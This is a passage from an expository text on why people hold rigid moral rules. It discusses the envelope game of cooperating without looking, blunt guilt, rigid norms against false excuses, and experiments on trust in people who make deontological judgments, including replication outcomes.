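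The envelope game has two players, a helper and her partner, and can last many rounds. At the start of each round the helper receives a sealed envelope containing the size of her temptation to defect, which is low with probability *p* and high with probability 1 − *p*. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Her partner sees both decisions and either ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

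When the helper cooperates, she earns *a* and her partner earns *b*. When she defects, she earns *L* if the temptation is low and *H* if it is high, and her partner gets *d*, a loss. Defecting always earns her more in that round, because *H* > *L* > *a* > 0. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that low temptations, which occur with probability *p*, are more common than high ones, and that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is negative. Her partner would therefore rather not deal with her at all if she cooperates only when the temptation is low.

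Suppose first that the helper cooperates without looking, meaning that she never finds out what cooperation will cost her this time, and that her partner leaves if she looks or defects. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*

The left side is the value to her of an unbroken relationship, which lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. The right side is the average temptation. Opening the envelope would end the relationship whatever she did next, so she cannot keep checking until a large temptation appears. The most she can expect to gain by cheating is therefore the average temptation from a single defection.

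Now suppose that she looks every time and cooperates anyway, while her partner leaves only if she defects. This arrangement is stable if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*

Here she can look at the temptation without risk and wait to defect until it is highest. To keep her cooperating, the relationship must therefore be worth at least as much to her as the highest temptation.

Suppose that *a* = 1, *w* = 0.8, and the temptation is 2 with probability 0.75 and 8 otherwise. The partner gains 1 when the helper cooperates and loses 4 when she defects. The relationship is worth 1/0.2 = 5 to the helper. The average temptation is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, and the highest is 8. Since 5 is more than 3.5 but less than 8, the two can sustain cooperation only if she does not look. The table shows her average earnings over the whole relationship, with her partner's in brackets.

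| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if she looks or defects | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 (5) | 5 (5) |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1 (1) | 5 (5) |
| Looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 2.75 (−0.25) | 6.875 (−0.625) |
| Always defects | 3.5 (−4) | 3.5 (−4) |

The figure of 6.875 is the total a selective cheat earns if her partner punishes only defection. She averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.75 a round. The relationship continues after a round only if the temptation was low and chance allows it, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Her partner averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 a round and loses 0.625 in total, although she cooperates three times out of four. He would lose less by leaving after the first round, and she would then earn only 2.75. If she never looks,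 she gives up the occasional 8 but earns 5, because he now has reason to stay.

With the same payoffs, not looking matters only when the chance of another round is between about 71 and 87.5 percent. Below that range, the relationship is worth less than the average temptation, and cooperation fails. Above it, the relationship is worth more than 8, so the partner has no reason to mind if she looks. This fits the way people don't much mind a business partner calculating when he would lose far more than he gained by cheating them.

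People do not need to work out this reasoning to act on it. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations of helpers and partners in which more profitable strategies spread, as they might through inheritance, learning or imitation. Starting from random mixtures of strategies, the populations often came to cooperate without looking under the conditions that the formulas predict. People might then just feel that it is wrong to look.

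### Partners who object, and helpers who peek

Strict partners leave a helper who looks, while tolerant partners leave only one who defects. When no helper looks, the two kinds earn the same, so tolerant partners can become more common by chance. Once tolerant partners exceed about 55 percent in the worked case, helpers do better by looking and cheating selectively.

Hoffman and colleagues reply that strictness is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that helpers look. This is true if anyone who looks will also cheat when the temptation is high, as a self-interested helper would here, because 8 is more than 5. But some people may look and still cooperate every time. After seeing a helper look and cooperate, a partner who stays will lose 0.5 on average if she is a selective cheat and gain 4 if she is reliable, so he should leave only if he is almost 90 percent sure that she is a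 cheat. Few people would be that sure after a question about the length of a paper, which may be why such questions usually cool a friendship slightly rather than end it.

The model also assumes that nobody can look secretly. Frank's theory of love instead requires that a person who is visibly in love today will be unable to leave tomorrow. Critics objected that evolution could have produced people who love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues consider their assumption more realistic. People often have to ask questions to learn what they would give up by doing something, and deliberation slows their answers, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate.

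Partners do not have to detect every peek. In the worked case, a helper who peeks in secret and cheats when the temptation is high earns less than an honest one if her partner notices more than a quarter of her peeks. This calculation ignores false alarms, in which a partner leaves someone who never looked. Still, observers need to notice a present act, which is probably easier than judging how a stranger would behave under a future temptation.

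Friends seem to dislike signs of looking. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which a gift from a stranger made people cooperate more with the giver, but the same gift from a friend did not. People also took offence when a close friend repaid a kindness immediately, though not when a stranger did. Simple reciprocity does not explain the offence, since it would predict that prompt repayment is welcome from anyone. But if friends are not supposed to keep count, prompt repayment suggests that one of them has. Talk of a prenuptial agreement may damage an engagement for the same reason.

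The envelope in the game contains only the helper's own temptation, so the game gives people a reason to want her to ignore that temptation, but not the effects of her act on others. Hoffman and colleagues make the same distinction about politicians, whom voters want to think hard about how many people a war would kill but not about how it would affect their chances of re-election. The argument therefore gives more direct support to rules that exclude self-interest than to rules that exclude all consequences.

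### A version without repetition

The relationship in the envelope game is valuable only because it continues, which leaves open whether the argument applies to single encounters. To address this, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, moved the partner's decision before the helper's choice to cooperate or defect. Chance sets the temptation, the helper chooses whether to look, and her partner sees whether she looked and either leaves or continues. If he continues, she cooperates or defects, and then the game ends.

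Suppose that a helper gains 5 from cooperating, while defecting gives her 2 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth. Her partner gains 1 if she cooperates and loses 4 if she defects, and both get 0 if he leaves. If she opens the envelope to see what she would gain from defecting, she will defect whenever she sees an 8. Her partner then expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 from staying, so he leaves. If she doesn't look, she cooperates because 5 is more than the average of 3.5 she would get from defecting, so he stays. She foresees both responses, so she keeps the envelope closed.

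More generally, the helper cooperates without looking when

(*H* − *a*)/(*H* − *L*) ≤ *p* < −*d*/(*b* − *d*)

where *d* is the partner's payoff if she defects under a high temptation. With the numbers above, *p* has to be at least one half and less than four fifths. If low temptations are more common than that, the partner accepts a helper who looks, because she so seldom has a reason to cheat. If they are less common, a helper who has not looked would defect anyway, and her partner leaves.

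The range is widest when the helper's largest temptations coincide with her partner's largest losses. If he would lose 9 instead of 4 when she yields to a high temptation, the upper limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If he would lose only 1, it falls to 0.5 and the range disappears. The temptation and the loss are both large in the case that concerned Tooby and Cosmides, a friend's serious illness. Leaving then would spare the healthy friend the most effort and do the sick friend the most harm.

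Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations that began with helpers who always defected and partners who always left. Individuals tended to copy others who earned more, and cooperation without looking could emerge. The model thus partly explains how a cooperative disposition could become common, which the trust game did not.

Explaining commitment by a refusal to look at the temptation has two limits. First, it assumes that the helper can look only before her partner decides. In ordinary life she could often look after he has committed himself, when she would gain by it, so something else, perhaps guilt, would have to stop her. Second, ignorance helps only when temptations vary. A trustee who always gets 6 euros for cheating and 2 for keeping faith already knows what he gives up by returning the money, so avoiding information cannot help him.

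People may also avoid learning things other than the size of a temptation. In another variant of the repeated game, Hoffman and colleagues let the envelope show how likely the two players are to meet again. People who never check will cooperate even in last dealings and in anonymous experiments, so others can rely on them there. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more with someone who had helped a third person while believing that nobody would have a chance to repay the help. Such help would have been a mistake for someone merely protecting a reputation, so observers learned more about the helper from it than they would have from help given in the expectation of repayment.

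### Do people avoid looking when others are watching?

If cooperating without looking at the cost earns trust, people should calculate less when others can see how they decide. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this in two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. They reported that participants calculated less when others could see how they decided, and that observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more. People who avoid calculating only to save mental effort would have no reason to calculate even less when watched.

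The finding has not held up well. Eight years later, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried to replicate one result from each of 26 papers, including this one, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They recruited 1,826 participants for this replication, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. By the project's main criterion, this means that the new data showed no statistically significant effect in the original direction. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that testing one result does not settle the others in the same paper, but the direct evidence that people avoid calculating in order to win trust is now thin.

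Punishment is another test case. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as punishing without looking, because an angry person retaliates without asking how much she will lose by it. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, examined the related possibility that people look especially virtuous if they punish without considering the arguments against punishing.

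Americans were invited online to sign real petitions. Democrats saw a petition to fire a professor or a police chief over remarks related to race, and Republicans saw one asking Amazon to stop selling "Blue Lives Murder" merchandise. Before deciding, participants could read news articles suggesting that the punishment was undeserved. Observers from the same party learned what a participant had done, rated that person, and decided how much of 50 cents to share with them.

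Observers rewarded signing. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats rated signers 24 points above non-signers, and Republicans rated them 22 points above. But signers who had ignored the other side were rated lower than signers who had considered it, by about 10 points among Democrats and about 5 among Republicans. Both groups also gave them slightly less money. Observers thought those who had ignored the other side were more loyal to the cause but less fair and less competent.

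A second study gave Democratic observers reasons to doubt a signer's loyalty, such as an uncle in the police. These doubts should have made proof of commitment more valuable, but observers still preferred signers who had read the opposing articles. Strongly partisan observers objected less to unreflective signing but did not favour it.

Jordan and Kteily then varied what observers could see. The table shows the share of participants who signed without opening any opposing article.

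| Participants | Observer | Nothing visible | Signing visible | Signing and reading visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Weak partisan | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Republicans | Weak partisan | 14% | 19% | 16% |
| Democrats | Strong partisan | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Republicans | Strong partisan | 12% | 20% | 19% |

When observers could see who signed, unreflective signing rose in every group except the first, because some people who signed for an audience did not read. When observers could also see who read, unreflective signing did not rise further, and in the first group it fell. Participants opened opposing articles more often in all four groups. Among Democrats with a weakly partisan observer, the share who opened them rose from 35 to 52 percent.

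The prediction that people win extra approval by punishing without looking therefore failed. This is limited evidence against the envelope game, because the opposing article in the experiment was about whether the target deserved punishment, whereas the envelope shows a helper what she stands to lose. A closer test would compare people who signed at once with people who first checked whether signing could endanger their own jobs. The experiment does count against the broader idea that people admire unthinking commitment as such.

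### Feelings that cannot make exceptions

Rules may also arise from a limit on people's feelings. Feelings respond to recognisable kinds of act, such as lying or stealing, and a person may be unable to feel exactly as much guilt as each particular lie deserves. In *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2007) asked how a society should instil guilt and feelings of virtue if it wanted to maximise welfare, given that instilling them takes effort and that the same feeling has to cover a whole group of acts.

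Suppose that any lie benefits the liar by 4. Nine lies in ten harm other people by 10, while the tenth, perhaps told to a violent man who is looking for his wife, benefits others by 6. Without guilt, people tell all ten. If they feel guilt worth 5 about every lie, they tell none. This prevents nine lies that each do 6 more harm than good, but also one that would have done 10 of good, so the net improvement is 44. Guilt that allowed for the exception would have brought an improvement of 54. If teaching people to feel the exception takes effort worth more than 10, guilt about every lie is the better choice. With these numbers, it is better than no guilt as long as more than five lies in eight are harmful.

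Kaplow and Shavell also explain that guilt is a suitable tool when it deters nearly everyone, because people who obey the rule feel no guilt and so there is little suffering. When most people would break the rule despite the guilt, they recommend using feelings of virtue to reward the few who keep it.

The result applies only partly to natural selection, which does not maximise a society's welfare, but the constraint still holds. If selection could shape guilt only for broad classes of act, it would favour guilt about every act in a class whenever that guilt benefited the individual more across the class than it harmed her in the exceptional cases.

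Blunt guilt and the envelope game explain rigidity differently. Blunt guilt is rigid because a finer feeling would be too hard to produce, and the person who feels it would be better off if she could make the right exceptions. In the envelope game, a helper who started making exceptions would lose her partner. If bluntness were the only reason for rigidity, people should welcome a good exception once somebody pointed it out. If rigidity also wins trust, they should be wary of anyone who finds exceptions easily, particularly in her own favour.

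### Excuses that nobody can check

People are quite good at making exceptions. They judge a diabetic who jumps a queue because he urgently needs sugar differently from someone who is merely impatient, and by middle childhood they can adjust moral judgments to circumstances in this way. Rigid rules therefore can't simply reflect an inability to think flexibly. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) address this puzzle in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, and argue that when a rule allows exceptions, cheats can pass off their violations as legitimate ones.

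In one model, people first choose whether to contribute to a shared task. Some face real hardship, such as illness, so contributing would harm them more than it would help others. Observers later decide whom to trust, knowing who contributed but unable to reliably tell real hardship from a false excuse. Under a flexible norm, they trust contributors and anyone whose excuse looks genuine, while under a rigid norm they trust only contributors.

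Suppose that 20 people in 100 face hardship and that 12 of them are trustworthy. Another 24 shirk and falsely claim hardship, and none of them is trustworthy. If observers believe all the genuine excuses and half the false ones, they excuse 32 people, of whom only 12, or about 38 percent, are trustworthy. If trusting someone is worthwhile only when the chance that they are trustworthy is at least one half, observers should stop accepting excuses. If they believe only one false excuse in ten, about 54 percent of the people they excuse are trustworthy, so they can keep accepting excuses.

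Under the rigid norm, someone who is genuinely ill must either contribute, which leaves the group worse off, or lose trust. But the norm also makes some opportunists contribute who would otherwise invent an excuse, and it can sustain cooperation where the flexible norm would collapse because people are too impatient or too good at inventing excuses. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and robustness.

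The model predicts that rules will be flexible among friends and relatives and for hardships that others can see, but rigid among strangers and for hardships that are difficult to see, such as stress or fatigue. For instance, people offer seats more readily to women late in pregnancy than to women in the early months, whose need may be as great but is less visible. The paper presents no new data, and most of these predictions have not yet been tested directly.

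This prediction is compatible with the envelope game, even though that game has been applied to love and friendship, where people dislike calculation most. The two models are about different people's conduct. A good friend may help without asking how much she will have to give up, and still forgive someone who was too tired to help in return.

### Why these rules and not others?

None of these arguments explains why people hold the particular rules they do. The conditions in the envelope game concern only the size and frequency of temptations and the harm done by giving in. They do limit which rules to expect, and Hoffman and colleagues predict that people will refuse even to consider an act when temptations to do it are rare but large and the act would do serious harm, as with selling a child or betraying a country. They add that nobody has yet shown that taboos follow this pattern. Hilbe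 and colleagues mention eating beef in India as something people may not even consider, but it is hard to see whom a secret meal would harm or why the temptation should be exceptional.

Kaplow and Shavell take the grouping of acts as given. They explain what happens if one feeling has to cover all lies, but not why people class lies separately from misleading silences.

In the model of Lie-Panis and colleagues, a norm's stability does not depend on the benefit of contributing to the shared task. Observers learn from a contribution because impatient people are less willing to make it, and they would learn just as much if it helped nobody. A pointless ritual could therefore be as good a sign of a reliable partner as honest dealing. That may help explain why loyalty tests and ceremonies are so common, but it does not explain why societies so often forbid lying, theft and killing.

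The gap is widest for rules that forbid harming someone even to help others. In a sacrificial dilemma, which asks whether to harm one person in order to save several, the person deciding usually has nothing to gain, so there is no selfish temptation to ignore. Hoffman and colleagues do not discuss these dilemmas, but they do explain Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and they apply their explanation to the belief that torture is worse than imprisonment. They suggest that someone who uses others when it is expedient may one day mistreat her own partners in the same way. People might distrust someone willing to sacrifice one person for several on similar grounds, but the model includes only two people and does not represent that choice. A rival theory holds that rules about kinds of act help onlookers agree on whose side to take in a dispute, which would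 give such rules a purpose unrelated to attracting partners.

A rule may be bad even where the account explains why people hold to it. Hoffman and colleagues give the ban on euthanasia as an example. People who insist on the ban may gain a reputation for holding life sacred, while others bear the consequences, including patients who would have chosen to die.

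## Whether people who refuse to calculate are trusted, and whether they deserve it

Most people say it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even if his body would stop it and save five workers on the track. The envelope game does not explain this judgment, because someone who refuses to push is not resisting a selfish temptation. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) suggest that partner choice explains it. Someone who says that killing is wrong whatever it achieves seems unlikely to sacrifice her own friends for a larger purpose. If people prefer her as a partner, she gains more from cooperation than someone who would push, and the feelings behind her judgment can spread.

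For rule-bound moral intuitions to work as commitment devices, people must trust those who make deontological judgments more than they trust others. For that trust to last, those who make such judgments must also be more trustworthy. Researchers have often tested whether they are trusted, but seldom whether they deserve to be.

### How much people entrust to someone who would not push

Everett and colleagues recruited Americans online and showed them how another participant had answered the footbridge dilemma. One partner would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one, while the other would refuse because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. In the first study, 195 participants rated the partner who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, by about one standard deviation on each scale.

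In the second study, 219 participants imagined playing a trust game with both partners. They would have sent 63 percent of their money to the one who refused and 40 percent to the one who would push. The third study used real money, and each of its 144 participants dealt with only one partner, so they could not compare the two directly. The amounts hardly changed, at 59 and 40 percent.

Everett and colleagues then varied the dilemma. In one version, a switch drops the man through a trapdoor, so nobody has to push him. In another, a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one worker. In a third, a troop leader can kill a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to the enemy, who will torture him to death.

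| Dilemma | Participants who would refuse to kill | Sent to a partner who refused | Sent to a partner who would kill | Preferred the partner who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge (real money) | 72% | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| Trapdoor | 61% | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| Side track | 27% | 53% | 59% | No clear preference |
| Trapped soldier | 25% | 51% | 64% | 41% |

The trapdoor result shows that participants were not just avoiding people who approve of physical assault. Everett and colleagues explain the side-track result by saying that the worker's death is a side effect, whereas the man on the footbridge is used as a tool. In their view, people look for partners who respect others, and they trust someone more for refusing to kill only when the refusal expresses that respect.

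A last study with 454 participants supports this reading. In it, the soldier asked either to be killed or not to be killed. Participants sent more money to partners who would do as he asked, and when a partner respected his wishes, they hardly cared what reason the partner gave. The hypothesis therefore changes, because the commitment that attracts partners seems closer to "I will not use people against their will" than to "I will never kill", and someone who holds it has to pay attention to what the other person wants.

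Everett and colleagues told 292 participants that their partner had found the footbridge judgment either very easy or very difficult. Among partners who would push, participants thought better of those who had found the decision difficult, and ranked them higher as possible partners. But the difficulty made no reliable difference to how much money participants sent them.

A 2017 replication by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets confirmed the main finding that people place more trust in partners who make deontological judgments. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the replication as successful in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*.

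### Do people trust rules, or people who agree with them?

In every row of the table, the partner who received more money had given the same answer as most participants, although the difference for the side track could be due to chance. So participants may simply trust people who agree with them. Everett and colleagues rejected this explanation. In their footbridge studies, the minority who would push sent about as much money to partners who refused to push as to partners who would. Of those who saw nothing wrong with pushing, 35 percent wanted to play with the partner who refused, while only 6 percent of those who thought pushing very wrong wanted the partner who would push.

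A later, larger experiment, reported in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), found the opposite. Participants imagined a doctor in a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room full of patients. The doctor can have the gas vented into a room with a single soldier. The story had 32 versions, which differed in, for example, whether the gas was lethal, how many patients it threatened and whether the doctor had caused the leak. Participants decided how many of 10 credits to send to each of eight partners, knowing how each had answered the dilemma.

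These details had little effect on how much participants sent, but whether the partner agreed with them had a large effect. Participants who would vent the gas sent about 2.7 credits more to partners who agreed with them than to partners who did not, and those who would leave the patients to the gas sent about 1.5 credits more. Most participants favoured venting the gas, so partners who would vent it and sacrifice the soldier received more overall.

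The analysis excluded 470 of the 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a question that the researchers later thought confusing, but including them did not change this result. The experiment used only one basic story, but a pilot study of 272 people found the same pattern for the footbridge dilemma, where most people refuse.

If this result is general, it limits what partner choice can explain. By these estimates, people who refuse to sacrifice someone would receive more credits overall only where more than about 64 percent of the population also refuses. Trust based on agreement could then maintain a deontological majority, but it could not explain how that majority arose, and it would maintain a consequentialist majority just as well.

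Rule-followers might also earn trust because they are easier to predict. Someone who knows that his partner never breaks a promise can predict what she will do without knowing much about her circumstances. If she were a consequentialist, he would also have to know what results she expected.

The experiments suggest that being predictable is not enough to earn trust. A person who refuses to divert the trolley because killing is wrong follows the same rule as one who refuses to push a man in front of it, and is just as easy to predict. Yet participants did not prefer him to someone who would divert it. They also sent less money to a partner who would leave a soldier to be tortured than to one who would kill him, although "never kill" is about as predictable as a rule can be.

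Predictability may still matter when the predicted behaviour is welcome. It might even explain why people trust those who agree with them, since like-minded people are probably easier to predict. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants how sure they were of a partner's behaviour. Everett and colleagues asked only how much money participants expected to get back.

### Refusing to harm and favouring one's own

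Consequentialism permits harming one person to help several, and it also requires people to count a stranger's welfare as equal to that of their own family. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) call the first instrumental harm and the second impartial beneficence. They argue that both should be disliked in a partner, because people want partners who will not harm them for the greater good and who will help them even when helping someone else would do more good.

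The dilemmas that tested impartial beneficence were about family. In one, a woman can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or help rebuild houses for flooded families. In another, she can pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to a charity that vaccinates children against polio. The table compares these with sacrificial dilemmas. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7 and come from the study of 953 people that included the trust game. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from a study of 485 people.

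| Response to the partner | Refuses to sacrifice one person | Would sacrifice one person | Puts family first | Puts the greater number first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game, out of 30 cents | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 73% | 57% | 71% | 72% |
| Rating as a friend | 5.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Rating as a political leader | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

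Putting family first made someone more attractive as a friend or spouse but brought no advantage in either game. This need not count against partner choice, because a woman who favours her grandson over strangers has no special reason to be kind to an anonymous partner, who is also a stranger. The ratings fit the earlier argument that people want partiality from those close to them, but they are only opinions about a hypothetical friend or spouse.

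The trust-game result for sacrificial dilemmas is also weaker than it looks, because it came entirely from a dilemma about testing a possible vaccine by injecting lab assistants with it. In the footbridge dilemma, which had produced the original finding, participants did not send significantly more to the partner who refused. Everett and colleagues suspect that online participants had seen that dilemma too often.

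These transfers may also be an imperfect measure of trust. The money doubled before it reached the partner, so participants needed half of the doubled sum back to break even. On average, they expected even the partner who refused to sacrifice anyone to return only about 38 percent. If they understood this as a share of the doubled sum, they were sending 20 cents and expecting about 15 back. They may have been expressing approval or being generous, as well as betting on the partner's honesty.

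People also want different qualities in different roles. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people see those who make deontological judgments as warm and those who make consequentialist ones as competent. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), by Everett and colleagues, describes an experiment with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. Participants learned what principles leaders had endorsed in dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic. They trusted leaders less for endorsing instrumental harm but more for endorsing impartial beneficence, both in what they said and in how they behaved.

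People everywhere may distrust those who would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but they do not distrust every kind of consequentialist. Citizens are usually strangers to their leader, so they gain from one who gives strangers' interests equal weight. This fits the idea that people favour whatever commitment would benefit them in a particular relationship.

### Do people who refuse to sacrifice others return more money?

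Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, compared people's reputations with their conduct. In their trust game, the trustor could keep 20 cents or send it all to the trustee, who then received 60 cents and could return any part. Sixty-nine percent of trustors sent the money when they knew that their partner had refused to open the trapdoor, compared with 58 percent when they knew that their partner would have opened it.

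The trust was misplaced, since trustees who had refused to open the trapdoor returned slightly less of the money on average (33.2 percent) than those who would have opened it (34.4 percent). A trustor who sent 20 cents would therefore get back 19.9 cents from a trustee who had refused and 20.6 cents from one who would have opened it.

A second experiment used the dictator game, in which one player divides 20 cents and the other has no say. Observers expected people who had refused to open the trapdoor to give away 30 percent, and the consequentialists, who had been willing to open it, to give away 24 percent. The consequentialists did give 24 percent, but those who had refused gave only 22 percent, so observers had overestimated their generosity.

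Only 72 people played as trustees, so these experiments could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups. The reporting is also unreliable in places. The regression gives a gap in trust of 21 percentage points, but the published percentages imply a gap of 11 or 12, and the paper prints the same test statistics for the observers' guesses as for the trustors' decisions. The finding that deontologists were no more generous does not depend on those figures.

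Results from other games are mixed. In the 2018 prisoner's dilemma study by Everett and colleagues, 77 percent of participants who had made consequentialist judgments cooperated, compared with 64 percent of those who had not. The non-consequentialists cooperated with 73 percent of partners who judged as they did, but only 55 percent of consequentialists. Consequentialists cooperated with 81 percent of partners who agreed with them and 72 percent of those who disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance.

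A non-consequentialist would therefore have done about equally well with either kind of partner, and a consequentialist would have done better with another consequentialist. Most participants said they preferred non-consequentialist partners, but nobody in that study had a material reason to prefer them. However, some of these consequentialists had answered the dilemma about the grandson, so the comparison doesn't isolate those willing to sacrifice someone.

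Some findings favour people who refuse to calculate. According to Capraro and colleagues, the 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets found that people who made deontological judgments contributed more to a common fund in a hypothetical four-player game, but were no more trustworthy than others in a hypothetical trust game. Capraro and colleagues also cite evidence that people who refuse to tell a lie that would benefit everyone involved tend to be more altruistic and cooperative in economic games. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several scored higher on antisocial traits and were less averse to causing harm in everyday life.

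The refusal to lie is especially relevant because people refused even though it left them worse off, rather than just giving an opinion about a hypothetical trolley problem. This suggests that following a rule may be a better sign of character than endorsing one.

### What an undeserved reputation does to the theory

People who voice deontological judgments gain from extra trust whether or not they deserve it. Suppose trustors send 59 cents of each euro to people who voice such judgments and 40 cents to people who do not, and the money triples before it arrives. A faithful trustee who voices the judgment and returns a third of what he receives keeps 1.18 euros. A cheat who returns nothing keeps 1.20 euros if he admits to being a consequentialist and 1.77 if he voices the deontological judgment. The extra trust almost makes up for what the faithful trustee gives back, but the cheat who voices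 the judgment gains more from it.

An undeserved reputation could therefore explain why people condemn pushing the man, but not why they would feel bound by any rule when following it would leave them worse off. The commitment account has to explain why they feel bound, because it holds that people gain from actually being bound.

Capraro and colleagues expect undeserved trust to fade as people learn from experience, but it might fade slowly. Trustors in their trust game almost broke even with both kinds of partner, so they would have lost almost nothing by preferring deontologists. Selection against this preference would be weak unless it led people to reject better partners or to trust cheats with much more than 20 cents.

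Everett and colleagues suggest a reason why cheats might not gain by mimicking people with strict rules. Someone who says that dishonesty is always wrong looks like a hypocrite if others catch her cheating, while someone who says it depends on the consequences can usually find an excuse. The strict statement is therefore riskier for a cheat than for an honest person, which could keep statements about honesty informative. This gives less reason to think that answers to trolley problems are informative. A person who condemns killing and then keeps the trustor's money has not contradicted herself, and in an anonymous game nobody would know whom to accuse.

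Defenders of the theory can also argue that the games offered too little money. In the envelope game, people who calculate will defect only when the temptation is high, and sixty cents may not have tempted anyone enough. Capraro and colleagues reply that earlier experiments found about the same trustworthiness at small and moderate stakes. They concede that people may become less trustworthy when stakes are very high, and that the change might come mainly from consequentialists. That result would favour the theory most, but their experiments could not have detected it.

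The games may also have measured the wrong conduct. Someone who refuses to push a person off a bridge shows an unwillingness to do harm, but may be no more willing than average to help others by returning money. Everett and colleagues add that deontological ethics is largely about duties to particular people, so those who take it seriously might be more faithful to friends and colleagues without being kinder to strangers they will never meet again. This is plausible, but the same objection applies to the evidence that others trust them, most of which comes from single games with strangers. In those games, participants gave extra money to partners who have not been shown to repay it.

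A further objection is that answers to imaginary dilemmas reveal little about character. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked people to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking one mouse instead. Participants believed the shocks were real. In a later exchange about the study, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) maintained that answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas had not predicted what participants did. If such answers do not predict behaviour in a similar real dilemma, it is not surprising that they fail to predict who returns money. Truly rule-bound people may still be trustworthy, since the dilemmas may not have identified them, but people then have no justification for trusting someone because of these answers.

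The signal might also have been reliable in the past. In a small community, neighbours could compare the moral rules people voiced with what they did when someone was ill or food was short. People who voiced strict rules without keeping them would soon have lost their reputation. The tendency to trust such statements could have evolved or spread by learning under those conditions, then survived in settings where nobody checks. This explanation is reasonable, but experiments with anonymous strangers cannot refute it. Researchers could instead test its prediction that, among people who have known one another for years and have had the chance to gain a great deal by betrayal, those who speak in terms of strict rules have betrayed others less often.

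## Other explanations of the same behaviour

Several other theories explain why people keep promises, return money and reject low offers in one-off dealings with anonymous strangers. These theories do not assume that people are treated better when others know they are committed to acting this way. Some also explain things that the commitment account leaves unclear.

### Decency as a cheap mistake

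*An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) gives the example of a tired traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a man at the airport, then goes to a job interview and finds that the man chairs the department. Sharing would have been a small nuisance even if they had never met again, whereas refusing may have lost him the job.

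Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argued that selection favours people who risk cooperating in a one-time encounter, because wrongly treating a repeated relationship as a single encounter loses them more. They simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In a typical run, half of the pairs played a prisoner's dilemma once and half played it repeatedly, and each agent received an imperfect clue about which game it was in. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and gave its partner 3. The agents weighed the clues correctly, but their readiness to cooperate when they believed a game was one-shot started near zero and could evolve.

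| Average length of a repeated game | Chance that a game believed to be one-shot is repeated | Chance needed for cooperation to pay | Cooperation that evolved in such games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

The third column is calculated for a partner who cooperates until the other player defects. Over ten rounds, an agent who cooperates earns 20 and one who always defects earns 3. In a single round, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. An agent who cooperates therefore risks losing 1 to gain 17, which is worthwhile if the chance of further rounds is above one in eighteen.

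The agents in these simulations could not read each other's character or acquire reputations, and groups did not compete. If the theory is right, decency towards strangers needs no explanation beyond ordinary reciprocity. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare this decency to the human appetite for rich food, which evolved when such food was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful. They explain punishment similarly, as a way of bargaining for better treatment later. People are more likely to punish someone they intend to cooperate with in future, which fits the bargaining explanation better than a fixed commitment to revenge.

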